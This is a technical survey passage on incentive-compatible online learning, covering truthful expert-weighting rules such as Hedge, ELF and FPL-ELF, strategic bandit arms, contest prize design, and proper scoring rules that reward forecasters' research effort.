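Frongillo and colleagues show how smoothing keeps reports close to beliefs. Fix everything except one report p and the outcome it refers to. A small increase in the expert's score raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to v = π(1 − π). As under multiplicative weights, v can differ between the two outcomes. The best report for an expert with belief b has the same form as under Sadeghi and Fazel's noisy selection:

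p = b / (b + (1 − b)A), where A = v₀/v₁

One outcome can change each expert's total by at most 1, and η scales that change down. A therefore lies between exp(−3η) and exp(3η), so it is close to 1 when η is small. It follows that p is within 4η of b.

An expert choosing a report doesn't know how the other rounds will turn out, but in every case its best report lies within the same narrow band around its belief. Its chance of winning is a concave function of the report, so it falls steadily on either side of the best one. Moving a report from outside the band to the band's edge therefore helps in every case. Reports outside the band are strictly dominated, and an expert can rule them out without predicting what anyone else will do.

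This guarantee is stronger than the usual one, which is only that an expert gains little by lying. An organiser could meet the usual guarantee by ignoring the scores 99% of the time and picking a winner at random, but contestants' reports could then be far from their beliefs, and the learner needs them to be close.

The limit of 4η is also looser than it needs to be. By the formula, the log-odds of the report, ln(p/(1 − p)), differ from those of the belief by at most 3η. A change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so the report is within 0.75η of the belief.

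The penalty R = ½Σπᵢ², another common choice, does not work. Once an expert is far enough behind, its score no longer affects the shares, so it has no reason to care what it reports.

#### The price of smoothing in a contest

For the contest in the table, Frongillo and colleagues set η to ε/40, or 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of beliefs. The winner is then within the gap after 200 ln(2K/δ)/ε² events.

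This count has the same order of growth as the one for honest contestants, but its constant is a hundred times larger, mostly because η is low. A forecaster who leads a rival by 0.1 points per event is 152 points ahead after 1,520 events, yet Hedge makes her only about 1.5 times as likely to win as that rival. Hedge needs far more events before a lead of 0.1 per event becomes decisive.

With 100 forecasters, ELF's bound is less than three times Hedge's. The gap grows with the number of forecasters, and at 1,000 the bounds are about 212,000 events for Hedge and 5.6 million for ELF. Using the tighter limit of 0.75η in the same proof would lower Hedge's bound for 100 forecasters from 166,000 events to about 31,000, because it permits a higher η.

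An organiser could choose a lower η to make strategising even less worthwhile, but the contest would then need more events. Monroe and colleagues instead suggest dropping the low scorers first, then using a smoothed rule with a higher η among the remaining contestants.

#### Hedge as a learner

Learners can run Hedge as usual in every round. An expert's report stays within the same band around their belief whichever later round they care about, so the band also holds if they care about any mixture of later rounds. This gave Frongillo and colleagues the first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts.

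The standard bound on Hedge's regret against reports is 2ηT + (ln K)/η. Misreporting by 4η changes a quadratic loss by at most 8η per round, so the belief regret is at most

10ηT + (ln K)/η

With the best η, this bound equals 2√(10T ln K). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0048 and the bound is about 960, compared with 303 for WSU with myopic experts. Replacing 4η with 0.75η lowers the bound to about 570. Even that is pessimistic, because it assumes that misreporting adds the largest possible loss in every round. If an expert's beliefs are accurate on average, misreporting by the full 4η, or 0.019, in every round adds less than 4 to its expected loss over the whole game.

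The theorem assumes that experts regard the events as independent and don't change their minds when they see each other's reports. It also treats the rivals' reports as fixed in advance. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds when experts can react to what the others did in earlier rounds.

### An exactly truthful learner for experts who plan ahead

A learner can use ELF by holding a new contest in every round. It runs the lotteries for all past rounds and selects the winner as its next expert. Freeman and colleagues proposed such a rule, ELF-X, in 2020, but gave no bound on its regret.

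ELF-X compares each expert's loss with the average loss of all the experts, while ELF leaves that expert out of the average. Komiyama and colleagues note that regret can't vanish without this change. If one of two experts has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, ELF always gives the point to the better one. An adversary who uses only such losses can therefore work out who is ahead and make that expert fail next. ELF-X gives the worse expert a 25% chance of the point, which keeps the leader hard to predict.

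Komiyama and colleagues proved the first regret bound for an exactly truthful rule of this kind. Their rule, FPL-ELF, hands out penalties where ELF hands out points. In each round the learner takes these steps:

1. For every past round, it draws one of the K experts at random as the candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ℓ, where ℓ is the candidate's loss in that past round. Nobody else gets a point for that round.
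3. It selects the expert with the fewest penalty points and breaks ties at random.

Before the next selection, the learner throws away all the results and runs every lottery again, with the latest round added. Over 10,000 rounds this takes about 50 million lotteries, which is little work for a computer.

With ten experts, an expert has a 5% chance of getting a penalty point for a perfect forecast and a 7.5% chance for a completely wrong one. Because these chances are close, the amount of luck is about the same for good and bad experts, which helps the regret proof.

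#### Why honesty is optimal

An expert's report matters only when that expert is the candidate. Its chance of getting a penalty point is then linear in its own loss, and having one point fewer improves its prospects in every later selection. No other expert can get a point for that round, so the outcome affects the competition only through this expert's point. Under belief independence, avoiding the point is therefore worth the same after either outcome. An expert with a strictly proper loss does best by reporting its belief, whichever future rounds it cares about.

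The learner sees every expert's loss but uses only one per round, because it draws a single candidate. Running a separate lottery for each expert would use all the losses, but Komiyama and colleagues show that this breaks truthfulness even with two experts and two rounds. The same outcome would then affect both experts' chances of a penalty. Avoiding a penalty matters more when it could decide the race, and how often that happens would depend on the outcome.

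The proof of truthfulness also relies on redrawing the lotteries. If the old results were kept, an expert might learn that it was too many points behind to catch up, and it would no longer have a reason to care what it reported. When the lotteries are redrawn, no expert is ever certain to lose, so honest reporting remains strictly better than any alternative.

Belief independence is harder to drop. Komiyama and colleagues describe an expert who thinks that a rival will either do badly in the first round and every later one, or do well throughout. The expert can compete only in the first case, so it should choose its first report as if it knew that the rival's forecast would turn out badly. If the rival has reported 0.9, the expert should lean towards outcome 0. Pollsters could easily be in this position, because a method that misses certain voters in one race is likely to miss them in the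 next.

#### Where the regret comes from

Multiplying an expert's penalty points for one round by 4K and subtracting 2 gives a number whose expected value is the expert's loss in that round. The expert with the fewest points therefore has the lowest sum of total loss and random noise. This makes FPL-ELF a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader, the method that Sadeghi and Fazel used to select several experts.

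The noise can put the wrong expert in the lead, which adds regret on the order of √(TK ln K). Regret also arises when the leader changes, and the bound includes up to 4K for each change.

Penalties help keep such changes rare. A leader can lose its place only by getting a penalty point, and it is the candidate in only one round out of K. If the lotteries awarded ordinary points, the leader could be overtaken whenever someone else won. The factor of 1/K cancels the K in the regret caused by a change, and the remaining regret depends on the probability that the race is close. Komiyama and colleagues bound that probability by roughly √(K/t) × log t in round t. Summing over rounds gives total regret of order √(TK) log T.

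To count the changes, they analyse a version of the rule that keeps old lottery results. In every round, this version selects each expert with the same probability as the real rule, so its expected regret is the same, provided that losses don't depend on past selections. Losses meet this condition because the experts report honestly, and beliefs and outcomes are assumed to be fixed in advance.

FPL-ELF's regret guarantee is weak over short games. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the part of the bound that covers the noise is about 7,700, and total regret can't exceed 10,000. Over a million rounds, that part falls to 0.077 per round, while the whole bound for Hedge is below 0.01 per round. These are worst-case limits, and FPL-ELF may do much better in practice.

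#### When only one forecast is visible

Komiyama and colleagues also adapted the rule to bandit feedback. In a small fraction of rounds, chosen at random, the learner selects an expert uniformly and records its loss. In all other rounds, it runs the penalty lotteries on only the recorded rounds, using the expert it selected in each one as that round's candidate. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, they recommend recording 10% of rounds.

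The rule's regret, of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T, grows faster than √T because the learner learns only from the rounds in which it explores. No earlier rule, even an approximately truthful one, had a no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback.

The learner can remove most of this extra regret by also paying a second, randomly chosen expert for a forecast each round. It can then use that expert as the candidate and still select any expert, which brings its regret back to the order of √(TK) log T. The forecasting agency that pays $1,000 for each piece of research would double its bill, but it wouldn't have to hire all its forecasters every round.

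Komiyama and colleagues suspect that the log T in their bounds comes from the proof. They conjecture that every exactly truthful rule for forward-looking experts has regret of at least order √(TK) when the learner sees all the reports, and they believe that the T^(2/3) under bandit feedback can't be improved, but they have proved neither. If both are right, experts who plan ahead make the learner's problem harder in a way that myopic experts don't, since with myopic experts WSU and TS-Prod match the best rates for honest ones.

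### Exact or approximate honesty

| Rule | Reports seen per round | Reports by forward-looking experts | Order of belief regret | Bound for K = 10, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | All | Within 4η of beliefs | √(T ln K) | 960 |
| FPL-ELF | All | Equal to beliefs | √(TK) log T | Above 7,700 |
| FPL-ELF with exploration | One | Equal to beliefs | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T | Constant not stated |

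Under Hedge, experts already have very little to gain by modelling their rivals. The usual argument for exact truthfulness is that it removes this gain entirely. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.0048, an expert that found the ideal misreport in every round would raise its chance of being selected at the end by less than 0.02 percentage points. Landgraf estimated a gain of ten percentage points. Few experts would model their rivals for a gain of less than 0.02 points, provided they understand the rule well enough to know the gain is that small.

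Exact rules have firmer advantages elsewhere. FPL-ELF remains truthful even when experts believe that their rivals' reports contain information about the event, as forecasters who respect each other normally do. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest that is truthful for experts who ignore such information but rewards false reports from those who don't. ELF and FPL-ELF also extend directly to events with more than two outcomes, while the theorem about Hedge covers only yes-or-no events. With an exact rule, an organiser can also tell contestants that honesty is their best policy without explaining a learning rate.

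These advantages have to outweigh a worse regret bound, which grows with √K rather than Hedge's √(ln K). For a learner that sees every report and has many experts, Hedge with a low learning rate looks like the better choice on present evidence. Under bandit feedback the learner doesn't face this tradeoff, because nobody has yet shown that an approximately truthful rule does better than the exactly truthful one.

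## How much effort a weighting rule rewards

A truthful weighting rule leads experts to report what they believe, even if they have done no research. An expert who knows nothing about a race, for example, believes the probability is 0.5 and reports 0.5. Whether an expert does any research depends on how much extra weight a better forecast earns, and that amount is tiny for an expert who looks only one round ahead.

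### The reward for one round of work

Freeman and colleagues don't model effort, but their WSU update determines how much an expert gains from it. The calculation below starts from that update and is not in their paper.

Under WSU, an expert's new share is a straight line in its own loss, with a slope of −ηπ(1 − π), where π is its current share. If work lowers the expert's expected loss by Δ, it therefore raises the expected share in the next round by

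ηπ(1 − π)Δ

Suppose there are ten experts with equal shares and 10,000 rounds, so π is 0.1 and the usual learning rate η is about 0.0152. Let Δ be 1/36, which is how much one trial observation reduces expected loss in the coin model of the next section. Making that observation then raises the expert's chance of selection by about 0.00004. If a selection is worth 1 to the expert and the observation costs 0.001, the cost is about 26 times the gain, so a myopic expert won't do the work. If each selection pays $1,000, a myopic expert won't do this research if it costs more than about four cents.

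The gain also depends on how much weight the expert already has:

| Current share | Gain in the next round's share | Later rounds needed to repay a cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000004 | 240 |
| 10% | 0.000038 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.000105 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.000038 | 26 |
| 99% | 0.000004 | 240 |

An expert with very little weight stakes very little, so even a large improvement earns it almost nothing. An expert with 99% of the weight also gains little by improving, because it supplies nearly all of the average that WSU compares it with. If it stopped working while its rivals carried on, its weight would take about 5,700 rounds to fall to 90%, and the learner would rely mostly on its forecasts throughout.

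A higher learning rate η would reward work more, but it would also weaken WSU's regret guarantee. To make the work worthwhile for a myopic expert with a 10% share, η would have to reach 0.001 / (0.09 × 1/36) = 0.4, which would raise WSU's regret bound, (ln K)/η + ηT, from 303 to about 4,006. That bound is useless, because a learner who ignored every expert and always forecast 0.5 would lose only 2,500 over the same 10,000 rounds. With twenty equal experts, η would have to be about 0.76, but WSU's guarantee only allows rates up to 0.5. The η that keeps regret low shrinks like 1/√T, so the reward for work also shrinks as the game gets longer.

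Bandit feedback changes little. Only the selected expert does any research, so each expert does research less often, but the version of WSU-UX with discounted losses changes an expert's share by more when they do. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the gain from one piece of research is again about 0.00005. A forecaster who took the agency's $1,000 research fee, did no research and honestly reported a guess would lose about five cents in expected fees from the next event.

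### Experts who care about later rounds

The same work is worth much more to a forward-looking expert, because the extra share lasts beyond one round. Suppose, as a first approximation, that the extra share stays the same size for the rest of the game. With n rounds left, the work is then worth n × 0.000038, which exceeds its cost of 0.001 when n is more than 26. The expert therefore works until roughly the last 26 rounds and then stops.

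The approximation is exact on average if the expert and its rivals have the same expected loss from then on. For an expert with a small share, the extra share grows if it keeps doing better than its rivals and shrinks if it does worse. These effects are large over a long game. Ignoring luck, an expert who works in every round while nine equal rivals idle would see its share rise from 10% to about 88%. If it idled while the other nine worked, its share would fall to less than 0.2%. It would save 10 in costs but lose about 750 of the 1,000 selections it could otherwise expect.

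Patience therefore induces most of the effort that a high learning rate would, without the extra regret. The number of idle rounds at the end grows only as √T, where T is the length of the game. In this example it is about 0.26√T, or 264 rounds out of a million. Twenty-six idle rounds add less than 1 to the learner's total quadratic loss, which is small compared with a regret bound of 303.

However, the result depends heavily on what the expert wants. An expert who values each round over about 4% less than the one before never works, because the discounted value of a permanent gain of 0.000038 is less than 0.001. A learner who doesn't know T and resets all shares to equal at the end of each stage also discourages effort. Each reset erases every lead, so experts have a reason to stop working shortly before it.

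The truthful and nearly truthful rules for forward-looking experts reward effort less than WSU does. Hedge, at the learning rate of 0.0048 that minimises its belief-regret bound, rewards effort about a third as much as WSU, and experts would stop working about 83 rounds before the end. Under FPL-ELF, the exactly truthful rule of Komiyama and colleagues, an expert's loss matters only if the lottery makes that expert the candidate, and the noise from all the other lotteries dilutes its effect. Under a normal approximation, experts would stop working about 220 rounds before the end.

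Other designs use the prospect of future work to motivate effort that nobody can check. In *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression*, Liu and Chen (2016) apply this approach to a learner who buys training data from people who can contribute repeatedly.

### When everyone idles and regret is zero

Suppose all ten experts are myopic. None of them works, and they all believe 0.5 and report it honestly. The learner forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.25 in every round, as does each expert. Regret is zero, and belief regret is also zero because the reports match the beliefs. By either measure the learner has done perfectly, although its forecasts contain no information.

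If each forecast had used one trial observation, the loss would have been about 0.222 per round. The difference adds up to 278 over 10,000 rounds, nearly as large as WSU's regret bound. Neither measure includes any of this difference, because both take the experts' beliefs as given and evaluate how well the learner chose among them.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified the general problem. Let f(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the learner has made the choices x₁ to xₜ. If losses respond to the learner's past behaviour, there are two ways to ask what another choice y would have cost:

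regret: Σ f(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret: Σ f(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ f(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret changes only the learner's current choice and keeps the real history. This describes an impossible situation, in which everyone reacts to what the learner actually did even though the learner is assumed to have done something else. Policy regret replays the whole game with the other choice and lets everyone react to it. The two measures agree when losses don't depend on the past. When losses do depend on the past, ordinary regret has no natural interpretation, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

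Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can get low regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose one choice provokes an opponent into assigning a loss of 1 to every choice in the next round. A learner who keeps making that choice has almost no regret, because in each round every other choice would have had the same loss.

When experts choose their effort, the useful comparison is between the learner and another rule for setting weights or payments, including the effort that rule would have brought about. Arora and colleagues mostly compare the learner with someone who makes the same choice in every round, which here would mean always following one expert. An expert who is certain to be followed has no reason to work, so this alternative may be as bad as the idle equilibrium. Compared with a rule that got every expert to make one observation, the learner in the example has a policy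 regret of 278.

Low policy regret is much harder to guarantee than low ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose there are ten options. The learner must have at least a 10% chance of starting with some particular one. The opponent identifies that option in advance and sets every option's loss to 1 in all later rounds if the learner starts with it, and to 0 otherwise. All options always have the same loss, so ordinary regret is zero. Yet over 10,000 rounds the learner loses at least about 1,000 on average, and it would have lost nothing by starting with a different option and staying with it.

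Opponents who remember only the last m choices are easier to deal with. The learner can commit to each choice for a block of τ rounds and treat the average loss over the block as one observation. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers nothing but the current choice, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always made it. If the underlying algorithm has regret R(T) over T rounds, policy regret is at most

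τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For an algorithm with regret of order √T, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). According to *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019), K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate for a fixed memory.

A forecaster that chooses its effort based on its current share doesn't fit this description, because its share under WSU depends on every round since the start. Forecasters want to be selected and dislike effort, but they aren't trying to hurt the learner. A designer can use these motives to protect it.

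### When the options are agents

Some research on bandits studies this kind of self-interest. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models each option, or "arm", as an agent, with contractors and investment managers as examples. When the learner selects an agent, the agent receives a private reward between 0 and 1, passes some of it to the learner and keeps the rest. The learner sees only the part it receives.

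Suppose one agent's reward is always 1, another's is always 0.8, and the learner runs Exp3. If the agents compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8, is selected in nearly every round, and keeps about 0.2 each time. If neither passes on anything, the learner receives the same reward from both and selects each about half the time. The better agent then averages 0.5 per round and the other 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing, and the learner gets nothing.

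Braverman and colleagues prove that the problem affects every algorithm with low regret in the ordinary adversarial sense. Their simplest proof uses two agents who each have rewards of 1 and can see what the other passes on. Each agent passes on nothing until the other defects by passing something on, and then passes on everything. After a defection, the rival offers the learner 1 in every round, so whatever the defector keeps is exactly what the learner loses by not choosing the rival. Low regret keeps this total small, which makes defecting unprofitable. Exp3's regret bound for two options over 10,000 rounds is about 167, so a defector gains at most about 168, while an agent who sticks to the plan collects about 5,000.

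Agents can collude to pass on almost nothing to the learner, even if they see only whom the learner selects, by keeping their market shares equal. An agent that has fallen behind, and is less likely to be selected next, passes on a tiny amount to attract the learner, while the one that is ahead passes on nothing. If one agent gets too far ahead, the other starts passing on everything. With two agents, an equal split works if their average rewards are close enough, and otherwise they can collude by dividing the rounds in proportion to those averages. With more than two, the proof requires the best two averages to be close, because a clearly superior agent would rather win every round at a lower margin than take an equal share.

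These equilibria are approximate, so an agent could gain by deviating, but only by an amount negligible relative to T. The theorems show only that bad equilibria exist. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a low-regret learner could do well in another equilibrium of the same game.

#### Paying the second-highest price

Their remedy borrows from second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

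1. The learner selects each agent once, and the amount w that the agent hands over counts as its bid.
2. The learner selects the highest bidder for almost all the remaining rounds and requires it to hand over the second-highest bid each time. An agent that fails to do so is out.
3. At the end, each agent gets about u + ln w extra rounds in which it keeps everything, where u is a constant.

The extra rounds make honest bidding optimal. For an agent whose average reward is μ, bidding w lowers its payoff by w at the start and brings extra rounds worth μ ln w at the end. The difference, μ ln w − w, is another form of the logarithmic scoring rule and is largest when w = μ.

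In the example, the learner receives 0.8 per round instead of nothing. Braverman and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest average in the worst case. The best agent only needs to be slightly better than the runner-up to win, and it keeps the difference.

The mechanism does all its learning at the start, so it fails if the agents' abilities change. Another weakness is that an agent may have to hand over more than it received in a round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) rules this out. There, an agent can report less than it received but not more, much as an online shop can conceal a sale that an advertisement produced but can't fabricate one.

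If going into debt is not allowed, the older mechanism needs a long trial phase of fixed length, during which agents can keep what they like. The bonuses that persuade them to be honest grow in proportion to the length of that phase, and the learner's regret is of order T^(2/3). Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace the fixed phase with successive elimination. The learner takes the agents in turn and drops any whose average payment is clearly below the leader's. Because an agent that keeps more for itself is dropped sooner, much smaller bonuses are enough to deter withholding. The last agent left must then keep its average payment at least about as high as the runner-up's, and it gets back the excess at the end.

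Honest reporting is then every agent's best strategy at any point in the game, whatever the others do. The regret, measured against the second-highest average and counting bonuses as costs, is of order √(KT log T). If the agents differ clearly in quality, the regret grows only as log T. Both rates are close to those for ordinary bandits.

#### Agents who can do better at a cost

In these models an agent can only withhold what it received by chance. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) comes closer to modelling effort. Its agents are workers on an online platform who can do a job badly to save effort or work harder to do it better, up to a personal maximum. Each wants as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible.

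Two standard algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy, do well here. UCB selects the agent with the highest optimistic estimate of quality, while ε-greedy usually selects the agent with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Esmaeili and colleagues attribute the algorithms' success to three properties: the algorithm quickly stops selecting agents whose work gets worse, an agent who raises its performance to the maximum never causes its rivals to get more jobs, and agents who always perform at the top level get nearly equal numbers of jobs. Under any algorithm with these properties, there is an equilibrium in which all the most capable agents always do their best.

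Competition can also remove the bad equilibria. If the best possible quality is 0.9 and the most capable agents average 0.5 without extra effort, four such agents are enough. If quality were lower, at least one of the four would get so few jobs that it would gain by working at full effort and taking over the rest.

Full effort is never a dominant strategy under a low-regret algorithm, because an agent whose rivals are all mediocre does better by staying just ahead of them. For the case where nobody knows the top level in advance, Esmaeili and colleagues add a second-price stage, and the learner again gets only what the second-best agent could deliver.

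They also assume that agents see neither whom the learner selected nor how many rounds have passed, as on platforms like Uber or Amazon Mechanical Turk. This prevents the market-sharing schemes that Braverman and colleagues describe. They also want to protect the learner when agents make mistakes. A pure second-price rule that drops anyone who falls short once can fail badly even if everybody is honest. With a 1% chance of a slip per selection, an agent lasts about 100 selections on average, so a handful of top agents would all be gone early in a game of 10,000 rounds. With UCB or ε-greedy, the learner always earns at least about what the best honest agent delivers without extra effort.

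### Withheld rewards and skipped research

Forecasting effort differs from a withheld reward in ways that partly help the learner and partly hurt it.

An agent that withholds a reward gains whatever the learner loses, so the temptation is as large as the damage. In the running example, a forecaster who skips an observation saves 0.001, while the learner loses up to 0.028. Skipping is therefore a much weaker temptation, and a modest reward can overcome it.

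In Esmaeili and colleagues' model, the learner observes exactly how much reward an agent hands over, but a learner that relies on forecasters can't observe their research. It sees only a forecast and one outcome, and luck plays a large part in both. In the coin model, a forecaster who makes one observation has a lower average loss than one who makes none, but its loss varies so much from round to round that the learner needs about 128 rounds before the difference reaches two standard errors. A forecaster must also decide whether to work before it knows how the event will turn out, whereas Esmaeili and colleagues' agents see their draw before deciding whether to raise it and to what level.

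Collusion is possible in forecasting too, but it looks more fragile. If ten patient experts all idle, each keeps its 10% share and saves effort worth 10 over 10,000 rounds. Under WSU, though, the reward for one round of work doesn't depend on whether the rivals work, so each expert is tempted to start. The agreement can hold only if the others notice quickly and retaliate by working too. An expert who works alone for r rounds gains a lead of about r × 0.000038, which it keeps after its rivals start working. That lead outweighs the effort of working for the rest of the game if r is more than about 26. If the learner publishes every report, rivals will spot an informative forecast at once, and the first expert to break the agreement gains almost nothing. Keeping reports and weights private makes the agreement much harder to police. Publishing forecasters' records, as FiveThirtyEight did, makes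 it easier to police, but also gives forecasters reputations worth working for.

### Unequal prizes and effort

A weighting rule can also be seen as a contest with a prize for every rank. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) brings together many results from decades of economic research on how the gaps between prizes affect effort. In its model, all contestants choose their effort at the same time, higher effort always beats lower effort, and the organiser divides a fixed budget among the ranks.

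When all contestants are equally able and know it, the division of prizes that produces the most effort depends on how the cost of effort rises, a result that Baranski and Goel credit to Fang, Noe and Strack. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last (a convex cost), more unequal prizes reduce effort, and the best contest gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last. If each extra unit costs less than the last (a concave cost), a single prize for the winner is best. If every unit costs the same, the division of prizes doesn't affect effort.

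Their formula for expected effort makes it easy to work out an example. Three equally able contestants compete for a total prize of 1, which goes either entirely to the winner or in equal halves to the top two:

| Cost of effort x | Average effort, one prize of 1 | Average effort, two prizes of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| x (linear) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| x² (convex) | 0.500 | 0.555 |

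A large top prize makes some contestants try very hard and others nearly give up. When effort costs are convex, each additional unit of effort costs a contestant more than the last, so spreading the same total cost more evenly across contestants produces more total effort.

Baranski and Goel prove that when contestants differ in ability and each knows only their own, a single prize is best for both linear and concave effort costs. This overturned a published conjecture that several prizes might be better. Moving prize money towards higher places raises the expected winnings of abler contestants and lowers those of the rest. If the money goes to first place, the gain in effort outweighs the loss. If it only moves between lower places, the result depends on the mix of abilities. For example, with ten contestants of two ability types and linear costs, shifting money from ninth place to eighth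 raises average effort only if at most two ninths of the population are of the less able type.

Each equal gain in accuracy probably takes more effort than the last, since halving a poll's sampling error takes four times as many interviews. For forecasters of similar ability, that favours spreading the prizes among several of them. But the model fits forecasting only loosely, because the most careful forecaster often loses to a lucky one. It also assumes that effort goes into something the organiser wants. Witkowski and colleagues accept that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, but they object that forecasters in winner-take-all contests put much of their effort into predicting each other, as Landgraf did in the Kaggle contest.

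Under WSU, very little of a myopic expert's reward depends on performance. With ten equal experts and η at 0.0152, the best possible round raises an expert's share from 10% to 10.14%, and the worst lowers it to 9.86%, so the expert keeps at least 9.86% however badly they forecast. A single ELF lottery among the same ten experts, for a prize worth 1, is just as truthful but makes the whole prize depend on performance. An expert who cuts their expected loss by 1/36 then raises their chance of winning by 1/360, or about 0.0028. This gain is about 73 times what the same work earns under WSU, and it is enough to cover the effort cost of 0.001.

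## Designing a payment that makes a forecaster work

Under the usual weights, a myopic expert gains about 0.00004 from one trial observation, so getting more effort requires an additional reward, most simply money. Honesty stays optimal if the learner adds a payment based on a proper scoring rule to WSU, because each rewards honesty on its own. The designer can choose from infinitely many proper scoring rules, which reward effort very differently.

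### Curvature and the value of information

Suppose the learner pays a single forecaster 1 minus her quadratic loss. If she holds belief b and reports it, she expects

G(b) = 1 − b(1 − b)

Plotted against the belief, from 0 to 1, G is a shallow bowl with a height of 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the bowl at that report. The line's height at any belief is the expected payment to a forecaster who holds that belief and makes that report. Each line lies below the bowl except where it touches it, so she expects the most when she reports her own belief. Every proper scoring rule can be drawn this way, with some other convex curve in place of the bowl.

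Now suppose she starts at 0.5, and some research will move her to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance. Mark the bowl above those two beliefs and join the marks with a straight line. At 0.5 the line has a height of 0.8125, which is what she expects to earn if she does the research. The bowl has a height of 0.75 there, which is what she earns if she doesn't. The gap of 0.0625 is the most she would spend on the research. In general,

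value of information = (average of G over the new beliefs) − G(old belief)

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call this the information gain and relate it to how curved G is. If G were straight between the two new beliefs, the gap would be zero and she would make no effort.

Another truthful rule pays 1 if the outcome she called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a V, with a height of 1 at the ends and 0.5 in the middle. The joining line now passes 0.25 above the point of the V, so the same research is worth four times as much as under the quadratic rule, although both rules pay between 0 and 1. The V has all its curvature at 0.5, which is where this forecaster starts. If she started at 0.8 and research could move her only to 0.7 or 0.9, the V would be straight over that range and the research would add nothing to her expected payment, while under the quadratic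 rule it would add 0.01.

### Flipping a coin for practice

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, presents a model, developed with George Noarov and Matt Weinberg, in which the forecaster chooses how much research to do. A coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Tomorrow someone will flip the coin once, and the forecaster must state the probability of heads. Today she can flip it as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. Weather services do something similar when they run a weather model 5 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain.

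After n flips and k heads, her belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2). On average, its squared distance from the true bias is

1 / (6(n + 2))

This is her excess quadratic loss. Even someone who knew the bias would lose 1/6 on average, because the flip itself is random.

Suppose the learner pays the forecaster M × (1 − loss), where M is the payment scale. After n flips, one more flip lowers her expected loss by 1/(6(n + 2)(n + 3)), and she makes it if M times this amount exceeds c. With M = 1 and c = 0.001, the eleventh flip raises her expected pay by 0.00107 and the twelfth would raise it by 0.00092. She therefore makes 11 flips, and her excess loss is about 0.013. The table shows the results for other values of M. Its last column is her expected pay minus what she would get for reporting 0.5 without any flips.

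| Scale M | Flips | Excess loss | Cost of flips | Extra expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 39 | 0.0041 | 0.039 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 127 | 0.0013 | 0.127 | 8.2 |

Below a scale of 0.036, she doesn't flip at all. Above that, precision gets expensive quickly, because multiplying the scale by 100 divides the excess loss by only about 10.

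The right scale M depends on how much accuracy is worth to the learner. If each unit of quadratic loss costs the learner 1, then at M = 1 the forecaster bears exactly the learner's loss, and she stops when another flip would cost more than it saves. Any higher scale pays for flips that cost more than they save. At M = 1 she also keeps a surplus of 0.06, which the learner could take back as a fixed fee without changing the forecaster's behaviour.

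These figures assume that she chooses the number of flips in advance. If she decides as she goes, the next flip is worth M × b(1 − b)/(n + 3)², which depends on her current belief. At M = 1, a forecaster who looks only one flip ahead stops after seven heads in a row, but continues to 13 flips if heads and tails stay balanced.

### The incentivisation index

For a general scoring rule, the next flip is worth about b(1 − b)G″(b)/(2n²), where G″ is the second derivative, or curvature, of the expected-score function.

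1. She flips until the value of the next flip falls to c, which happens after about √(b(1 − b)G″(b)/(2c)) flips.
2. With n flips, the typical error in her estimate of the bias is √(b(1 − b)/n).
3. Putting the first expression in place of n makes the typical error proportional to the fourth root of c × b(1 − b)/G″(b).

Averaging over all possible biases gives the incentivisation index. If the learner cares about the error raised to the power ℓ, it is

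Indexℓ = ∫₀¹ (b(1 − b) / G″(b))^(ℓ/4) db

A lower index means a more precise forecaster. For squared error (ℓ = 2), her expected error approaches √(2c) times the index as c shrinks.

Doubling every payment would lower any rule's index, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg scale each rule so that the average score is 1 for someone who knows the bias and 0 for someone who reports 0.5 without flipping. On this scale, the quadratic rule pays 12 × (0.25 − loss), its curvature is 24 everywhere, and its index for squared error is 0.080. With c = 0.001, the squared error predicted from the index is 0.0036. The earlier calculation for a fixed number of flips, with M = 12, gives 43 flips and a squared error of 0.0037.

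The theorem holds in the limit as the cost per flip approaches zero, and only for rules whose curvature stays above some positive number and doesn't change too abruptly, which excludes the V-shaped rule. Simulations by the same authors suggest that the ranking also holds at ordinary costs.

#### The best rule for precision

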